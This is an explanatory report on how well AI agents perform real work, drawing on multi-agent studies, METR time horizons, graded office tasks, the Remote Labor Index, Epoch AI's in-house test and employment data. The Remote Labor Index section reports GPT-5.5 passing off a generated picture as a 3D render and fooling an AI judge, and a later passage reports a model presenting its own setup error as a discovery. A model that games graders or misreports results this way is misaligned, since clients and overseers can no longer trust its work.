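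How well the work divides seems to matter more than the number of agents. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and share what they found on a forum. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, reports that the team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. Much of the difference arose because the team searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw, but only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. When tasks depended on each other, adding agents did not necessarily help. When each agent held part of the information needed for a decision, groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than one agent that had all of it.

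Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to divide, because agents can prove separate statements and a computer can check that they fit together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A smaller team had already produced one, so the result is better evidence that agents can coordinate than that they can make discoveries.

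Coordination may keep improving. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to cooperate instead of relying on clever instructions. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide and recombine work as a separate resource from raw effort, and whichever is scarcer limits the pace of research. Better agent teams would raise that limit, but they would still need laboratories. Google DeepMind researchers quoted by Clark expect physical resources and experiments to hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of ideas.

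Naam's argument is therefore mainly about breakthroughs. Most employers have many separate, ordinary tasks rather than one very hard problem. An insurer with 100,000 claims could give each claim to a different agent, and the agents would hardly need to communicate. But using many agents would help only if a single agent could already settle a claim properly.

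## How AI systems perform on real work

An insurer could test whether an agent settles claims properly by giving it real claims and asking experienced staff to mark the results. Researchers have run similar tests on thousands of office tasks, on freelance projects and on the regular work of one research organisation. If premise 5 holds, success at separate tasks should carry over to projects and jobs. So far, models have generally done worse on tests that include more of a job, although the tests differ in other ways too.

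### Thousands of tasks marked by experienced workers

The broadest test drew its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They prepared about 12,000 written examples of more than 6,600 such tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each example. People with experience of the work then scored every answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it.

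A score of 7 means the manager would accept the answer without edits, so the model has substituted for a person on that task. An 8 matches the work of an average employee, and a 9 is better. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models scored at least 7 on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on more than 70%. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were acceptable, 50% were at least average and 27% were superior. Success rates ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on installation, maintenance and repair, though the latter figure covers only the parts of that work that can be done in writing.

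Mertens and colleagues separated the effect of a model's size from that of its age. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer leading models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. So size alone helped little on long tasks, and other changes between 2023 and 2025 helped more. We can't simply credit this to architectural insight, because developers also used more computation, better data and much more reinforcement learning in those years. The researchers suggest that models may need extra training in combining short tasks into long ones.

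The test left out much of what a task involves at work. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, the model had to answer in 700 words or fewer, and it couldn't open files, use software or ask anyone a question. The 70% therefore applies only to the work that remains after somebody has noticed the task, collected the relevant facts and written them down. Those earlier steps may be most of a bookkeeper's work on a disputed invoice.

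### A flat curve and a steep one

The best-known measure of how AI copes with longer work is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀(length)))

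The number *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b*, which is negative, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes, and it might also fail at a task that takes a person five minutes.

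GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14½ hours, roughly 200 times as long, or a doubling every four and a half months. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. The 14½-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough for such a model to fail. METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more.

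Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their office tasks and found a much gentler slope (*b* = −0.27, compared with −1.08 in METR's original data). The table shows the effect of this difference for two models that both succeed on 60% of 90-minute tasks.

| Slope | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (−0.27) | 66% | 60% | 53% | 51% |
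| METR's tasks (−1.08) | 82% | 60% | 34% | 24% |

On the steep curve, a better model soon succeeds at a whole range of tasks that earlier models nearly always failed, which the researchers compare to a crashing wave. On the flat curve, success rates rise slowly across all tasks at once, like a tide. The flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. The horizon for office tasks doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, but each doubling added only about two percentage points to the success rate, compared with about eight on METR's slope.

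An employer might prefer a model whose success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. A model that does nearly all short tasks correctly and fails most long ones is easy to manage, because the firm can give it only the short ones. A model whose success rate falls gradually is reliable at hardly any task length. Even by late 2025, the best models reached an 80% success rate only on office tasks of about five minutes or less.

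Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data changed its slope only to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. The researchers think the kind of task is a better explanation. Most of METR's tasks involve software or research and have a definite right answer, so one bug can mean failure, while a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph. The prompts may also have contributed. A task that takes a person fifteen hours because the facts are scattered across ten people's files is much shorter for a model that gets them all in the prompt.

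If the trend continues, leading models will do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. The researchers call this a fast scenario because they expect growth in computation to slow. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not yet show a slowdown. But the forecast covers only written tasks that someone has already prepared for the model.

### People working with a model

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured what more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers produced, each working with one of 13 models or without one. The tasks, such as revising a financial report, analysing an experiment or comparing contracts, took about 26 minutes each. Experienced people in the same profession graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for an adequate submission and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so they had a reason to work both quickly and well.

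Having any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and total earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Improvements from one model to the next were smaller. Each year of progress in the leading models cut the time for a task by 8%, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3%. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to computation and 44% to better algorithms.

These figures fit the growth of computation. Training compute has risen about fivefold a year, or 0.7 of a power of ten. By Merali's estimate, that should save about 4.4% of the time each year, a little over half of the 8%. Brute force helps slowly, since by the same estimate a thousand times as much training compute would save only 18% of the time, or less than five minutes of a 26-minute task. The split between computation and ideas is rough, however, because the yearly effect is only narrowly statistically significant.

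The gains Merali found came mainly from analysis and writing, where a model added $1.58 a minute to earnings. It added only $0.34 a minute, too little to distinguish from zero, on tasks that needed several steps with other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants had a text chat with few tools, so the model could often only describe what to click. Models can now operate the software themselves, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show, so the gap is probably smaller today.

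The result on quality is harder to explain. Models with more training compute produced better work on their own, but people's work was no better when they used a strong model than a weak one. Merali thinks that people stop once the result seems good enough. The bonus can't fully explain this, since the average grade was well below the 5 needed to earn it. Perhaps participants edited out some of the improvements or didn't recognise good answers.

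If people limit the models this way, a firm could buy better models for years and see little improvement in its staff's work. It would get the benefit only by letting the model work alone, with nobody to correct its mistakes.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models working alone on complete projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI collected 240 projects, most from online freelance platforms. Each has the client's brief and files, and the finished work of a paid professional. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

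When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results for the models of mid-2026. The table's middle column shows its percentages converted back into numbers of projects.

| System | Projects out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
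| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 38 | 15.8% |

Some reports give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1% rather than 15.8%. Both figures are consistent with 38 successes, out of 236 projects for the higher figure and 240 for the lower. The difference would be explained if four projects were unfinished and the higher figure left them out. The 15.8% figure is better because it counts unfinished work as a failure, which is more useful to an employer.

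Part of the increase came from a better setup. The newest models had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. Employers can copy all of this, so the result is a fair measure of what AI can do, but it doesn't isolate the improvement in the models.

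If every attempt used the full $150 budget, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, plus the cost of checking which results were acceptable. The median project in the index originally cost about $200. A sensible client would greatly reduce the cost by using the model only for the kinds of work it does well.

Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones, whereas success on Mertens and colleagues' office tasks fell slightly with length. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. They received the same brief and files as the freelancer, so extra preparation in the prompts can't explain why length made no difference.

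Scores depend heavily on the choice of work. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in GDPval, its own test covering 44 occupations. The same model automated 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI points out that experts devised the GDPval tasks, whereas the freelance projects are real commissions, and that the two tests ask for different kinds of output. A bookkeeper's documents look more like GDPval tasks than like an animated advertisement, so the freelance figure may be too low for ordinary office work. It may be too high in other respects, since the index, as United Nations University notes, leaves out customer service, project management and other work that requires live contact with people.

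The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and compared them. The Center had adjusted this agent to agree with people about earlier models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 18% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6%, and 19% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, but GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with a separate image generator, so a judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the problem.

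This is a problem for any plan to have one model check another's work. It is also a problem for training, because a developer who used such a judge to give rewards would teach the model that a faked picture is as good as a real one. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is still useful for tracking progress.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

A freelancer can work from a brief and deliver a file, but an employee also has to fit in with colleagues, follow the organisation's standards and decide what is worth doing. Epoch AI tried to cover more of an employee's job by giving models work from its own office. According to Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background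 information as a new employee, and one attempt with no help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged AI models' work by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgement or learn a style from examples.

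Hong and colleagues would have rejected the models' work on every one of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. So a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the jobs. It also doesn't mean that a person would need only a third of the usual time to finish the work, because the requirements that the models missed may be the hardest ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics, but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

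Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with those two models and four others. Again none met the standard for employees, although the two in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Three weeks is a short time to expect a change. The test is also small, and the organisation behind it does more analytical work than most.

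In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own tasks with AI models, which failed at all of them. Epoch AI reports that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine at first but had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho estimated a 50% chance that a model could write a publishable article by late 2028 or early 2029.

Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work.

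### Missing skill, missing context or poor judgement

These failures bear on premise 5 differently depending on their cause. A developer can often supply a missing skill with more training. Missing context is a fact about the firm or the client that the model never received, and only the employer can supply it. Poor judgement is harder to fix, because the model has the skill and the facts but fails to work out what they imply.

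| Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Corrupt files in early freelance projects | Missing skill with software |
| Mishandled footnotes when moving an article to a website | Missing skill with software |
| Crude 3D bathroom with a generated picture in place of a true render | Missing skill, then poor judgement |
| Overcrowded chart, despite many examples of the house style | Poor judgement |
| A mistake in an experiment reported as a discovery | Poor judgement |

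In the last case, Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. It had everything it needed to notice the error, and an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup before the models.

Lack of skill was a more prominent cause of failure in earlier systems. Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* reports that in the original Remote Labor Index, nearly half of the projects were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and almost a fifth had basic technical faults. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues saw,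 though both accounts rest on few examples.

No failure in the table comes from missing context, largely because of how the researchers designed the tests. Mertens and colleagues put every relevant fact in the prompt, the freelance clients had written their briefs for strangers, and Epoch AI gave the models the same background as a new employee. None of the tests lasted long enough for a model to need what an employee learns in the first six months. The tests therefore provide little evidence about Patel's objection that people are valuable because they learn on the job. The models still fail at an earlier stage, where they only have to match a competent newcomer.

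Judgement may improve with general training, as mathematical reasoning did. If it improves slowly, the case for substitution would be weaker, because nobody can write an automatic check for whether a chart is too crowded for its readers or whether an odd result deserves suspicion. A developer would need people to grade thousands of such decisions, and Merali's result suggests that people do not always get the best out of a strong model.

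### Jobs and productivity so far

The clearest early signs of AI replacing human workers come from freelance work, where a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied demand on an online platform before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Demand for skills that the chatbot could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the level they would have expected without the launch. The sharpest falls were in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled.

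Among employees, the effects seem to fall mainly on young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

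Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum found a similar pattern in 2025 in data on 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI later employed fewer junior staff than firms that didn't, mostly because they hired fewer people. If AI is the cause, firms may begin replacing workers by leaving jobs unadvertised, which layoff counts would miss. But technology companies, which employ many of the young people in occupations exposed to AI, also hired less after interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which helps but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

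Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, and all these studies predate the agents of 2026, so the findings cover fairly weak models in their first two or three years.

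Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) mentions the payments company Klarna, which retreated from AI-led customer service, and the consultancy Deloitte, which gave a Canadian province an AI-generated report full of errors. Both had used AI for work that it could do acceptably most of the time.

The effect is harder still to find in national productivity. Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. An earlier estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose method Merali adapted, was below 1% for the whole decade because it treated AI's ability as fixed. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, so an extra 1.8% a year would more than double that rate and be easy to see. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a smaller effect.

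National figures also combine the use of AI with the business of building it. Epoch AI calculates that official statistics understate American economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they miss some of the value created by Nvidia, which designs chips but has other companies make them. Correcting this would make AI's contribution look larger, but it would be evidence that firms are buying many chips, not that AI is doing people's jobs.

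### Why scores rise faster than economic effects

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in offices. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare either with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

Even an accurate score can rise a long way without much effect on employment, because somebody still has to check the work. Suppose that a task takes a person 60 minutes, that checking the AI's answer takes 15, and that the person does the task again from the start whenever the answer is wrong. The average time is then

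15 + 60 × (share of answers that are wrong)

If the model succeeds 60% of the time, the person spends 39 minutes on each task. This falls to 33 minutes at 70% and 18 minutes at 95%. Checking takes 15 minutes, so the time can't fall below that until the firm trusts the model enough to stop checking, and then it falls to zero. Most of the improvement Mertens and colleagues measured makes workers faster, but a last small improvement in reliability may replace them. Bottleneck tasks add to this effect, since a person freed from one task may still be needed for the next.

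Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured what models can do, not what firms use them for. A firm has to gather the information for each task, connect the model to its systems and satisfy its regulators, and a small firm may never recover the cost. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Their benchmark therefore covers only fields where they expect the best models to be worth the money, such as chip design and finance. And Mollick points out that most jobs involve more than using a computer.

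These obstacles support the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, but they don't fully explain slow adoption. In the staff-work test, Epoch AI had already gathered the information, set up the accounts and paid for the models, and the models still failed. When Fable 5.1 became good enough at basic charts, Epoch AI began using it to make them almost at once. Epoch AI studies AI for a living and is unusually willing to adopt it, but its experience with charts suggests that some firms will adopt AI quickly once a model can do a whole task.
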